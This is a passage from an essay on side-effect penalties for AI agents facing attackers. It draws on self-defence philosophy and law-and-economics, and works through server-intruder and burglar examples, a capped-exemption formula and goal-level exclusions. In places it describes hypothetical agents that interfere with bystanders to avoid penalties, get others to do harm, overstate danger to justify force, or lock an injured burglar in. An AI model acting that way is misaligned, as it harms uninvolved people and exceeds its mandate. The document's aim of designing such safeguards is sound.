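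Setting the attacker's coefficient to zero doesn't work in one version of the reward. To be fair to whoever is worst off, Alamdari and colleagues suggest multiplying each party's value by its coefficient and taking the smallest result. With a coefficient of zero, the attacker's result is 0 in every state. This is lower than the owner's 2 or 10, so the smallest result is always 0 and the owner's welfare no longer affects the choice. A designer using this formula has to remove the attacker from the list of parties instead.

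Zero weight also makes the agent indifferent to how much it hurts the attacker. Suppose a third choice would wreck the attacker's life, lowering their value to −100, while the owner still gets 10. With the attacker's weight at zero, this scores the same as patching, so the agent does whichever is quicker.

A negative weight is much worse. With a weight of −1 in the plain weighted sum, the agent's score is the owner's value minus the attacker's:

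| | Owner | Attacker | Owner minus attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the hole | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Patch it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wreck the attacker | 10 | −100 | **110** |

The agent now prefers patching to leaving the hole, as intended, but it far prefers wrecking the attacker to either. It would do so even at the owner's expense. If wrecking the attacker also reduced the owner's value to −80, it would still score 20, twice as much as the patch. Making the weight less negative does not solve the problem, because any negative weight rewards harm to the attacker without setting a limit on it. At −0.1, wrecking the attacker scores 20 when the owner keeps the full 10.

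In the plain sum, a small positive weight works better than zero or a negative one. At a weight of 0.5, leaving the hole scores 5, patching scores 10 and wrecking scores −40. Any weight between 0 and about 1.3 puts patching first, but the upper limit falls as the attacker's stake grows. It is about 0.9 if the stake is 9, and 0.01 if it is 800. An attacker who knew this could raise the stake, for instance by building a business on the stolen access.

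The decreases-only form has no suitable weight at all. If α is the attacker's weight and the owner's is 1, the scores are:

- leave the hole: 2 + 6α
- patch it: 2
- wreck the attacker: 2 − 100α

Patching beats leaving only if α is negative and beats wrecking only if α is positive, so the penalty alone cannot make patching beat both. A task reward for patching, if there is one, can.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant whose AI system is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether or not the waste is toxic. If the penalty is large, the plant does not operate, and if it is small, the plant may release poison. They conclude that adjusting the size of a penalty is no substitute for specifying, at least roughly, which effects are bad.

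### A baseline without the attack

Another fix is to keep the two weights equal but change what counts as a loss. If the baseline is a world in which nobody attacks the server, the attacker's baseline value is 0 and the owner's is 10. The decreases-only form then caps each agent's value at its baseline.

| | Attacker's value after the cap | Owner's value after the cap | Decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|
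| Leave the hole | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch it | 0 | 10 | **5** |
| Wreck the attacker | −100 | 10 | −45 |

In this example, the cap is the best of the repairs. The agent patches the hole, and the size of the attacker's stake no longer matters, because the cap reduces a gain of 6, 9 or 9,000 to zero. The agent also has a strong reason not to wreck the attacker, who still counts as much as the owner.

But the numbers in the baseline now depend on a judgment that the owner is entitled to a secure server and the attacker is not entitled to anything obtained through the security hole. They no longer describe how things are or what would happen by default. Someone has to make that judgment, and philosophers who study harm have found such judgments hard to avoid.

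*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes a *default utility* an explicit part of its definition of harm. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative would have been and that falls below the default. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no claim to them, so the default is to have none and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, the default is to receive them, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is plausibly harmed in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

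By this definition, patching the hole harms the attacker if the attacker's default is 6, but not if it is 0. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and accept that reasonable people may disagree about what it should be.

The caddy's claim seems to rest on past practice, but past practice can't be all that matters when the agent is an attacker. An attacker who has used the hole every day for years also has a settled practice, and it would be odd if this gave them a claim to continue. Robert Nozick's work on coercion deals with the same difficulty. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, the normally expected course of events, from a moral baseline, the morally required one. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The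 proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the slave would be better off than usual, but a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should beat him at all.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient of the proposal prefers. That gives the right result for the slave, but it cannot settle a conflict between two parties. The attacker prefers the baseline with the hole, and the owner prefers the one without it. A penalty that covers both has to use the moral baseline, at least where the two baselines differ.

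### When the baseline is in dispute

The moral baseline is easy to state for an ordinary theft but harder in other cases. Suppose the "attacker" is a former customer who uses the hole to download family photographs after the company closes their account. If they are entitled to the photographs, their baseline is 6 rather than 0. Patching the hole then takes something from them, so perhaps the company should return the photographs first.

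*Extortion and trade negotiations* gives examples of disputes in which the two sides assume different defaults. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. When a company wants to cut pay, the union's default is the usual pay and the management's is a profitable company. Each side can sincerely regard the other as making threats.

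A conflict may have no attacker. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the noise would have harmed the confectioner and allowing it harmed the doctor, so Coase thought it misleading to see one of them simply as the source of the harm. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He also argued that if the parties can bargain without any cost, the same activity will go ahead whoever has the legal right, and the right affects only who pays.

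This resembles the expected-value form when applied to the server. If the attacker's stake is 6, the hole closes no matter who holds the right, because an owner with no right to a secure server would pay the attacker between 6 and 8 points to give it up. If the stake is 9, the hole stays open, but an attacker with no right to use it would have to pay the owner between 8 and 9 points for access. The considerate agent produces the same outcome without the payment, so when the attacker has 9 at stake, it leaves the hole open and the owner bears the whole loss.

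This is a good reason not to rely on totals when someone takes what they could have asked for. Coase's argument does not support relying on totals in that case, because the parties cannot start to bargain until they know who has which rights.

The no-attack baseline needs a view about entitlements, but this is not a decisive objection because an initial-state baseline needs one too. It assumes that all the parties are entitled to whatever they have when somebody switches the agent on. *Extortion and trade negotiations* adds that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. That is plausible for a rule such as "nobody may use an account without permission", but it is less help to the customer with the photographs, who may have had no chance to adjust.

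### Answering for what other people do

Another drawback of the no-attack baseline is that the agent loses points for another party's actions. It scores 4 points less if it leaves the hole than if it patches it, even though somebody else carries out the attack.

An agent may interfere with people to avoid incurring such penalties, a problem known as *clinginess*. The agent that takes away someone's meal to keep later tasks possible is clingy. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) observed the same behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant when the penalty used the starting state as its baseline. The agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, although this did not help it reach its goal any sooner.

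Krakovna and colleagues (2020) test for an incentive to interfere by removing the task reward and checking whether any policy scores better than the default. With the no-attack baseline, patching the hole scores 5 and the default of leaving it scores 1, so the agent has an incentive to interfere. It also has one with the expected-value form, where patching scores 5 and the default scores 4.

Most people would welcome an agent interfering to patch one hole. But the same penalty covers every attack the agent could prevent, including one on a neighbour's server or a burglary across the street. An agent that is supposed to renumber pages might abandon that task to look for intruders. The surest way to prevent all attacks is to control what everyone can do, and an agent that tried this would disempower many bystanders.

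If the agent is never penalized for what others do, it can avoid the penalty by getting others to do the damage. For example, it could publish the server's password and let an attacker damage the server. The penalty therefore has to count attacks that the agent brings about, but not other attacks.

One way to limit the interference is to give the two parties different kinds of baseline. The attacker's is always the world without the attack. The owner's depends on the agent's job. If the agent is responsible for the server's security, the owner is entitled to its protection and the baseline is 10, as before. If the agent is there to renumber pages, the owner's baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, which is 2. The scores are then:

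| | Security agent | Page-numbering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the hole | 1 | **1** |
| Patch it | **5** | **1** |
| Wreck the attacker | −45 | −49 |

The page-numbering agent has no reason to look for intruders. If someone asks it to patch the hole, even a tiny task reward is enough to make it do so, because the penalty no longer counts the attacker's loss. Neither agent has any reason to wreck the attacker.

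The inaction baseline still doesn't protect the owner from the page-numbering agent itself. The agent could steal the files just before the attacker does and incur no penalty, because the owner would be left with 2 points anyway. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar case in which a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp moments before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them. Under their definition, the bombing counts as harm because the refugees would have lived without it, if we hold fixed that the rebels did not in fact strike.

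For the server, the corresponding comparison holds fixed that the attacker never took the files, so the owner loses 8 points from the agent's theft. The page-numbering agent therefore needs two baselines for the owner, 10 for losses it causes and 2 for losses it only fails to prevent.

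## Liability to defensive harm: when an attacker's losses stop counting

If side effects are measured against a baseline without the attack, the gains an attacker hoped for don't count as losses, but stopping an attack can also take away things that belong to the attacker. Suppose an intruder steals data through their own account on a shared server. If an agent suspends the account, the intruder also loses access to their own files, and a penalty that covers everyone would count that loss.

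Philosophers of self-defence discuss a more extreme form of this problem. Everyone has a right not to be killed, yet almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks you may kill a would-be murderer to save your own life. The usual explanation is that the would-be murderer is *liable to defensive harm*. Someone is liable in this sense if they are responsible for a threat and would not be wronged by the harm needed to stop it. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone responsible for a threat.

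McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes liability from desert. If people deserve to suffer, there is a reason to make them suffer even when nobody is in danger. Liability matters only when somebody has to suffer a harm, and it helps to determine who that should be. Using a negative caring coefficient for an attacker confuses the two, because it counts the attacker's suffering as good in itself.

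Liability also differs from consent. A boxer has agreed to be punched, while an attacker has agreed to nothing and loses protection by attacking.

A third justification for harm is that it is the lesser evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of an engineer who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a workman. The workman still has a right not to be killed. Saving five lives may override that right, but a slightly better outcome overall would not, and many people think he would be owed compensation. By contrast, a would-be murderer stopped in self-defence has no claim to compensation and may not fight back, and outsiders may help the intended victim.

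A side-effect penalty can treat a liable attacker differently from a bystander by leaving the attacker's loss out of the sum, up to a limit. It still counts the bystander's loss, though a large enough gain may outweigh it.

### Five people who might have to die

Philosophers test theories of liability on cases where you will die unless you kill someone else. These five come up often:

- A man who hates you drives a truck at you across a meadow.
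- A frightened resident has heard that a murderer is on the loose. You are the murderer's innocent twin, and when you knock to ask for help, the resident lunges at you with a knife.
- A careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through sheer bad luck, and it swerves towards you.
- The wind blows someone down a well, and you are at the bottom. The fall will kill you, but you will cushion the other person, who will survive.
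- A villain sends a trolley towards you. You can blow it up, but the explosion will also kill a bystander next to the track.

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, starts with the truck. It isn't enough to point out that the driver will otherwise kill you, because once you aim your antitank gun at him, he can point out the same about you. Her argument therefore relies on rights:

1. You have a right that the driver not kill you.
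2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he has no right that you not kill him, and you may do it.

None of these steps depends on fault. Thomson imagines that a villain has drugged the driver and made him temporarily insane. He would have a perfect excuse for running you over but no right to do it, so you keep your right that he not kill you. She extends the argument to a man whom a villain pushes off a cliff above you, even though he isn't doing anything. On her account, the person falling down the well is liable too. The bystander is not liable, because the third step is false of someone who was never going to kill you.

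McMahan objects that a boulder or a charging tiger can harm you but cannot wrong you, and that someone who falls on you has no more control than a boulder. Helen Frowe raises another objection, about people who are in the way. Someone who blocks your escape from a fire out of malice seems liable. If neither fault nor agency matters, someone who blocks it innocently should be liable too, but Thomson thinks you may not kill such a person.

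### Blame, responsibility and respect

According to the *culpability account*, people are liable only if they are to blame for the threat. Only the man in the truck, of the five, is liable on this account. Critics find that too narrow. Quong, in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), imagines terrorists who kidnap a man's son and order the man to kill ten officials. We may not blame him for obeying, but it is hard to believe that nobody may stop him by force.

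Lars Christie (2022) defends the account in *Mortal Mistakes*. He argues that the father may be blameworthy even if the rest of us, who might have done the same, are in no position to blame him. Criminal law also does not usually accept duress as a defence to murder. Christie also thinks we judge the resident harshly because lunging at a stranger who has shown no weapon is rash. This is a fair point about the example, but a more careful resident could make the same mistake, and the twin would be in just as much danger.

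For McMahan, liability requires moral responsibility but not blame. People are liable if they act voluntarily and without objective justification, and thereby threaten someone who is not liable and has not consented. They must also have been able to foresee some risk. The driver meets these conditions, because everyone knows that driving is slightly dangerous. Someone must now suffer the whole harm, and McMahan thinks it fairer for this to be the person who chose to take the risk.

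A villain has secretly turned a man's phone into a detonator, and the call the man is about to make will kill you. Liability requires that he could have foreseen the harm, and he couldn't, so he is no more liable than the person in the well.

Opponents reply that a tiny foreseeable risk is a weak reason to lose one's life, and that the pedestrian also took a risk by walking near a road. McMahan admits that the difference between the two is slight and that most people have only weak intuitions about the case.

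On Quong's account, as Christie presents it, liability depends on how people treat the rights of others. You are liable for an action if, given the evidence, it would be permissible only if somebody lacked a right that they in fact have. The resident is liable, because stabbing the twin would be permissible only if the twin had lost the right not to be stabbed. The driver is not liable, because careful driving is permissible even though pedestrians have all their rights.

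Christie offers a counterexample to Quong's account. Albert diverts a trolley towards Betty because he hates her. He ignores misleading evidence that this will save five people, who were never in danger. Diverting the trolley was permissible on the evidence, even if Betty had all her rights. The account therefore implies that Albert is not liable, although he is trying to murder her.

| Who is liable? | Thomson | Culpability account | McMahan | Quong |
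|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the truck | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceived resident | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Careful driver | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person in the well | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bystander by the track | No | No | No | No |

Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014) also bases liability on moral responsibility, so the man in the truck is liable and the person in the well is not. In later work she is among the philosophers who think that people such as the driver and the resident should bear the losses when the risks they take turn out badly. But she also holds that people who are not responsible for a threat can have a duty to bear defensive harm. So it may be permissible to kill the person in the well even though they are not liable.

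On Frowe's view, bystanders are never liable, and only a lesser-evil justification can permit harming them. Barry (2018) disagrees in *Material Contribution, Responsibility, and Liability*, because some people who pose no threat are still morally responsible for one. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia is a woman who lets a man drown because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Frowe's rule is safer for a side-effect penalty, because if failing to help could make people liable, an agent could find a reason to exclude almost anyone from protection.

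### Innocent threats on a network

A hijacked laptop is an everyday equivalent of the rigged phone. Criminals are using it to attack a server without its owner's knowledge. On Thomson's account, an agent could erase the laptop if nothing else would stop the attack, and the owner's lost photographs would not count. On the other three accounts, the photographs would count in full.

If the agent can block the laptop for an hour, all four accounts allow it. The owner loses little and the server's users are spared much more, so blocking is justified as the lesser evil even if the owner is not liable. The accounts lead to different choices only when stopping an innocent person would harm that person about as much as it spares the victim, or more.

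It therefore seems best to reserve the exemption for culpable attackers, who are liable on every account. An agent that counts a liable person's losses can still stop that person when enough is at stake, but if it exempts someone who isn't liable, the penalty does not protect them from the exempted harm. The disadvantage is that the agent would not kill the resident to save the twin, because it would be weighing one life against another, although three of the four accounts would allow the killing.

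### Choosing how to stop an attack

Even a murderous attacker keeps some protection from harm. Thomson thinks that if you could stop the man in the truck by shouting that you will shoot, you must do that instead of shooting him. This is the *necessity* condition, which traditionally requires the defender to use the least harmful of the methods most likely to work.

McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, shows that the traditional form gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a victim can save herself either by breaking an attacker's arm or in a way that breaks a bystander's finger. The broken finger is the smaller harm, but she should break the arm, because the attacker is liable and the bystander is not. But if she must either kill the attacker or bruise the bystander, she should bruise the bystander.

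Harm to bystanders can also outweigh a higher chance of success. McMahan imagines ten attackers who are about to kill 100 people. Killing all ten has a 99% chance of saving the 100. Killing one is certain to save them, but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks a rescuer should kill the ten and accept the slightly lower chance. The necessary option is the one with the best balance between the harm it prevents and the harm it does.

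The same reasoning applies to the intruder on the shared server, here with invented figures. If nobody intervenes, the server's owner will lose 20 points. We can find the best balance from the last column, which adds the owner's expected loss, a quarter of the intruder's loss, and five times other users' losses, since only a much larger benefit can justify harming bystanders.

| Response | Chance of stopping the theft | Owner's expected loss | Intruder's loss | Other users' loss | Weighted harm |
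|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| End the intruder's session | 50% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10.25 |
| Suspend the account for a week | 95% | 1 | 6 | 0 | **2.5** |
| Delete the account and all its files | 100% | 0 | 106 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Shut down the server | 100% | 0 | 1 | 15 | 75.25 |

The best response is to suspend the account. The traditional rule allows only the two responses that are certain to work, and it requires shutting down the server because that does less total harm than deleting the account. The other users would then lose 15 points because of a thief they had no connection to.

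Any weight for the intruder between 0.01 and 1.8 gives the same result as a quarter, but at zero the agent would delete the account, because that reduces the owner's expected loss by one more point. So even if an attacker's losses are no reason to let the attack continue, they still have to count when the agent decides how to stop it.

Philosophers disagree about whether unnecessary harm wrongs the attacker. McMahan thinks it does, because nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm. Frowe thinks attackers can be liable to any proportionate harm that would stop the threat, even if a less harmful method was available. Designers of the penalty do not have to settle this, since both philosophers agree that the defender should not inflict unnecessary harm.

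### How much harm is proportionate

Sometimes the only effective defence is still too harsh. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on the carpet, and Victoria can prevent it only by killing her with a flamethrower. Killing Angela would be necessary but *disproportionate*, so Victoria has to put up with the slap.

McMahan separates two tests of proportionality. *Narrow* proportionality limits the harm done to people who are liable, and may allow a defender to do an attacker more harm than the attacker threatens. *Wide* proportionality limits the harm done to people who are not liable, and requires the benefit to be much greater than the harm. If someone throws a grenade at an attacker and it also injures a passer-by, the narrow test applies to the attacker's injuries and the wide test to the passer-by's.

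The narrow limit is hard to put into numbers. Quong assumes readers will agree that you may not kill somebody to save your finger. *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the "Stringency Principle"* raises the question of what argument supports this claim.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the limit should be lower for less responsible attackers. McMahan thinks it should. Quong disagrees and compares two muggers, one of whom is acting under mild pressure from others. It would be odd if a victim could use more force against the mugger who is not under pressure. The example shows that small differences in responsibility may not matter, but it does not show that a careful driver is liable to as much harm as a murderer.

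### A capped exemption

Necessity and proportionality can be combined in one rule. Let H be the harm that an action does to an attacker, measured from a world without the attack, so that losing the hoped-for gains does not count as harm. Let N be the harm done to the attacker by the best way of stopping the threat, and let P be the greatest harm that would be proportionate. The penalty then counts

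max(0, H − min(N, P))

Harm to an attacker adds nothing to the penalty up to the necessary or proportionate amount, whichever is smaller. Any harm beyond that counts in full, as does all harm to people who are not liable.

Suppose that P is twice the loss the attacker threatens. For the intruder on the shared server, P is then 40 and N is 6, so the first 6 points are free:

| Intruder's losses | Suspend the account (6) | Delete everything (106) |
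|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 6 | 106 |
| Do not count | 0 | 0 |
| Capped exemption | **0** | **100** |

If the designer multiplies bystanders' losses by five, the excess should get the same weight, because the intruder is no more liable to it than bystanders are. Deleting everything would then incur a penalty of 500.

In this case, an agent responsible for the server's security would suspend the account even if the intruder's losses counted in full, because the owner has so much at stake. If the owner stood to lose only 5 points and everyone's losses counted equally, suspending the account would score 6.25 points of harm and ending the session would score 3.5. The agent would then just end the session, leaving the thief an even chance of succeeding. With the exemption, it would suspend the account. The exemption also matters for an agent that isn't responsible for security and whose penalty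 doesn't include the theft. Without the exemption, a 6-point penalty could be enough to make that agent refuse a request to suspend the account.

The proportionality limit matters when the threat is small. If a user posts advertisements that make the owner lose 1 point, and the agent can stop them only by deleting the account, P is 2. Deleting the account would incur a penalty of 104, so the agent tolerates the advertisements.

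Large groups of attackers are a problem for the rule. If 100 accounts take part in the theft and the agent has to suspend them all, the rule permits 600 points of harm to prevent a loss of 20, because each suspension passes the test on its own. Some philosophers accept this, but others object to the lack of a limit, especially if the attackers are not fully to blame. One remedy is to give exempt harm a small weight, such as 0.05. A single suspension would then count as 0.3 points, but 100 of them would count as 30, which is more than the 20-point loss from the theft.

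### When the threat is over

Liability covers a particular harm done to stop a particular threat. Once the agent has suspended the account and the theft has stopped, N falls to zero, so if the agent comes back the next morning to delete the files, all 106 points count.

McMahan makes the same point with a woman who shoots an attacker in the leg. If that stops him, she wrongs him by then shooting the other leg. McMahan thinks it would be just as wrong for her to wait until both legs were in line and hit them with one bullet.

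An attacker also isn't liable to a harm that cannot stop the threat. McMahan describes a murderer who has strapped himself to the lever that will send a trolley into his victim. The victim can give him a painful electric shock, but it won't make him let go. He may deserve the shock, but he isn't defensively liable to it, because it would protect nobody.

It is less clear whether someone who is liable for one threat may be harmed to stop another. In another of McMahan's cases, one villain is pulling the trigger of a gun that you have secretly emptied, while a second is about to shoot you through a narrow window. You can survive only by killing the first so that his body blocks the window. McMahan is inclined to allow this, but he worries that there is no clear line between this and killing attempted murderers for their organs. He ends by arguing that people are liable only if they actually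 help to cause a threat. In a later discussion of war, he likewise ties liability to specific wrongs that people are responsible for.

Designers have good reason to follow the strict version. An agent that treated the intruder as liable in general might use the intruder's account to trap a different thief or search the intruder's private messages for unrelated crimes. If the intruder is already preparing another theft, the exemption can continue, but only for what is needed to prevent that theft.

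### Whether the agent can tell who is responsible

The rule depends on facts that an agent may not have. In *Self-Defense*, Alexander (2011) points out that people have to defend themselves before the attack they fear, yet almost none of the literature discussed how sure they must be that the attack will happen or that the attacker is to blame.

Quong tries to reduce the difficulty by judging people against publicly verifiable standards of conduct rather than by their intentions. Christie replies that the evidence a person has can be as hard to discover as their intentions. Suppose only someone with an advanced degree in electronics would notice that a phone has been turned into a detonator. A stranger cannot tell whether the man holding it has such a degree, or therefore whether he is liable.

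The cap makes such mistakes less serious. If the agent wrongly takes a customer for a thief, the customer loses access for a week but keeps the files, because the exemption never covers more than the 6 points that seemed necessary. If the customer's losses had a weight of zero, the customer could lose everything. But the agent can also misjudge N or P. An agent that exaggerates the danger will allow itself more force, so the estimates should not come only from the system that is trying to stop the attack.

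### Defending other people

An AI agent has no life of its own to protect in these cases, so it needs a justification for defending others. Thomson argues that you may kill the man in the truck because he would otherwise violate your rights, and that an outsider may kill him for the same reason.

Some permissions may not extend to outsiders. Quong thinks you may kill the person falling down the well, who is not liable, because you may give extra weight to your own life. An agent with no special tie to either of you has no such reason to favour you. The falling person might also be allowed to fight back, and the agent would have no better reason to help one side than the other.

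The same is true when both sides are justified. McMahan imagines a pilot in a just war whose attack on a military target will kill some civilians nearby. He thinks the pilot is not liable, because the attack is justified, but the civilians may still shoot the plane down. Outsiders have to stay neutral. So an agent has to determine whether someone's conduct is wrongful before exempting them. For example, a security tester who breaks into a server with its owner's permission is not an attacker.

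Victims may also refuse help. Several philosophers think that an outsider may defend people only if they have not validly refused. On one version of this view, the benefit to anyone who refuses does not count when judging whether the defense is proportionate. If the server's owner wants to leave the intruder alone so that investigators can watch, P should include only the losses of other people who still want protection.

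### Leaving it to the police

Even if an intruder is liable, a company's software isn't necessarily the right party to act. Thomson remarks that private individuals have no business handing out punishment. Something similar might apply to force in general, since courts and police have procedures for finding out what happened and can be held accountable for their mistakes.

Part of the answer is that an attacker is liable only to necessary harm. In one of McMahan's examples, a woman can either kill her attacker or retreat safely and call the police, who will restrain him without hurting him. He is not liable to be killed, because killing him is unnecessary. Similarly, if an agent can report a theft and the authorities will stop it in time without harming the intruder, N is zero and suspending the account is no longer exempt.

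The authorities will often be too slow. The law allows private people to use reasonable force in an emergency, although a burglar who suffers excessive force may still have a claim in court. An agent could have a similar permission, but only for temporary measures on systems its principal controls. It could lock an intruder out of the principal's server, but it would have to leave the intruder's own computer to the police.

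## Excluding harmful goals instead of whole agents

The capped exemption helps only once the AI has identified the attacker. A designer can instead keep protecting everyone, including attackers, but exclude certain goals from the penalty. If burglary is excluded, the AI is not penalized for taking away anyone's chance to commit one, whether or not they were planning to.

To do this, the designer takes the options penalty that counts only decreases and gives every goal g its own weight w:

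penalty(a) = Σ w(g) · max(0, H(g, ∅) − H(g, a))

H(g, a) is how well a person could achieve goal g after the agent takes action a, and ∅ again stands for doing nothing. The sum covers all the goals of everyone affected. Harmful goals have weight 0 and all others have weight 1.

### A burglar with three goals

Suppose an agent controls the doors of an office building at night. A burglar has cut his hand climbing in through a window. He would like to burgle the storeroom, go home and see a doctor. If the agent does nothing, the burglar's chances of doing these are 9, 10 and 8 out of 10.

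The agent can lock the storeroom, which stops the burglary and affects nothing else, or it can lock every door until morning, which reduces all three numbers to 0. Stopping the burglary earns the agent 5 points. Locking the storeroom uses up 2 of those points, and locking everything uses up only 1 because it takes a single command. The table shows the agent's reward minus the penalty.

| Which of the burglar's goals count | Do nothing | Lock the storeroom | Lock every door |
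|---|---|---|---|
| All three | **0** | −6 | −23 |
| None | 0 | 3 | **4** |
| All except burglary | 0 | **3** | −14 |

If all three goals count, the agent lets the burglary happen. If it excludes the burglar entirely, it shuts him in overnight to save one point, even though he is injured. If it excludes only his goal of burglary, it locks the storeroom and lets him leave.

If the storeroom has no lock, the agent might hold the front door shut for ten minutes until a guard arrives, which also leaves it 4 points before the penalty. Suppose this lowers the burglar's chance of getting home from 10 to 9 and of seeing a doctor from 8 to 6. The penalty is 3, which is less than 4, so the agent holds the door. If the burglar is bleeding badly and the delay lowers his chance of seeing a doctor to 1, the penalty is 8 and the agent lets him out. An agent that excluded the burglar from its penalty altogether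 would hold the door in both cases.

For the storeroom itself, excluding the burglar's goal has the same effect as using a baseline without the attack, because either way he loses nothing by missing out on the loot. But if the goal is excluded, the agent does not have to work out what the world would have been like if the burglar had stayed home.

### Preferences that do not count

The idea is older than side-effect penalties. Utilitarians judge an outcome by total welfare, or by how far it satisfies everyone's preferences, and critics object that this counts cruel and bigoted preferences. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority increases the total. A considerate reward that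 adds up everyone's welfare has the same problem.

One response is to give the minority rights that no total of preferences can override. Goodin (1995) thinks in *Laundering preferences* that this gives up on preferences too soon, and suggests first trying to filter out the harmful ones. A starving man's wish to hurt somebody may be as strong as his wish for food, but it can be left out of the total.

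The economist John Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, the total that he thinks morality should maximise. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Harsanyi otherwise holds that only people's own preferences determine what is good for them, though he counts the preferences they would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully. He accepts that a sadist might still be a sadist after careful reasoning. But he argues that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice.

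Other utilitarians see no need for an exception. J.J.C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself and that we dislike sadism because sadists do harm, which the utilitarian total already counts. R.M. Hare added that in real life the victims' suffering will outweigh the sadists' pleasure. Chang replies that, for any given strength of hatred, the suffering won't outweigh the pleasure if there are enough haters per victim. If a million people would each gain 0.001 points from seeing somebody humiliated, their total gain would be 1,000 points, and an agent that runs a large online forum could easily have an audience of that size. Giving such preferences a low weight only raises the number of haters needed to outweigh the suffering, so Chang would exclude them completely.

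Ronald Dworkin would instead count only *personal* preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and exclude *external* preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. If external preferences counted, what people get would depend partly on how much others like them.

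Dworkin described counting external preferences as a form of double counting. H.L.A. Hart objected that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. Dworkin later said that the phrase only summarised his argument, which is that a theory based on equal concern for everyone can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less. Chang sees no contradiction in counting the wish, but points out that the right policy would then depend on how popular a bad theory is.

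Dworkin's rule also excludes kind wishes, such as a mother's wish for her child to recover, because they are about somebody else. This matters less than it might seem, because the child is protected too. More strangely, the rule excludes the satisfaction an environmentalist gets from recycling, because that satisfaction derives from a view about what others should have. Chang would count people's moral convictions about how to live their own lives, but not about how others should live.

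None of this excludes the burglar's goal. He wants the laptops for himself and has no malice toward anyone, so Harsanyi's list does not cover his goal, and his preference is personal by Dworkin's definition.

### Whether a thief's gain is a benefit

Economists who study law have argued about this case directly. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treats crime as one of many activities that harm others. He defines the net damage from crime as the harm to society minus the gain to offenders.

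If a stolen laptop is worth $500 to both the owner and the thief, the transfer itself does no net damage by this definition. Becker adds that theft is still wasteful. If thieves compete, the value of their time, equipment and risk of prison will roughly equal the value of what they steal. Society therefore loses about $500 worth of effort that could have produced something.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that society values what people gain from murder, rape or arson, since it has branded such gains illicit. He concedes that an arsonist may warm the neighbouring houses, but finds such benefits too rare and small to matter. Lewin and Trumbull (1990), in *The social value of crime?*, argue that criminal law does more than put a price on harm, because calling conduct criminal expresses a judgement that it has no social value.

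Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, cites a good reply by David Friedman. Economists who sort people into the deserving and the undeserving, and then ignore any benefit to the undeserving, are assuming their conclusion, because rules against the undeserving will then always look efficient.

This sorting can greatly change which outcome counts as best, as an example Miceli adapts from Coase shows. A rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and each animal does $15 of damage to the crops. The first animal is worth $40 to the rancher, the second $30, the third $20 and the fourth $10. If both parties' gains count, the best herd size is three, with a combined net benefit of $45. If straying is a crime and the rancher's gains don't count, the best size is zero. If killing stray cattle is the crime and the farmer's savings don't count, the best size is four, with a combined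 net benefit of $40.

Friedman's objection is serious for legislators, who have to decide what to forbid. An agent guarding a storeroom usually doesn't make that decision. It can rely on existing law to establish that the laptops belong to the company, so ignoring the burglar's interest in them isn't circular. Where ownership or blame is unclear, as with the cattle, the agent should count both sides' gains.

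Steven Shavell, whom Miceli also quotes, says society seems to place little value on a criminal's enjoyment of the victim's suffering, but more on other benefits of crime, such as reaching a destination on time. Excluding goals one by one preserves some of this distinction. If a freezing hiker breaks into an empty cabin, the AI can ignore the goal of burglary but still count the goal of surviving the night. If it locked the hiker out, it would incur the full penalty for the loss of that second goal.

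Stigler also gives a reason to leave offenders something to lose. If the penalty for minor assault and for murder is execution, someone who has committed the assault has no reason left not to kill. Similarly, if a burglar expects an agent to lock him in, wipe his phone and freeze his bank account as soon as he touches the window, he may as well carry on to the storeroom.

### The torturer and the deer

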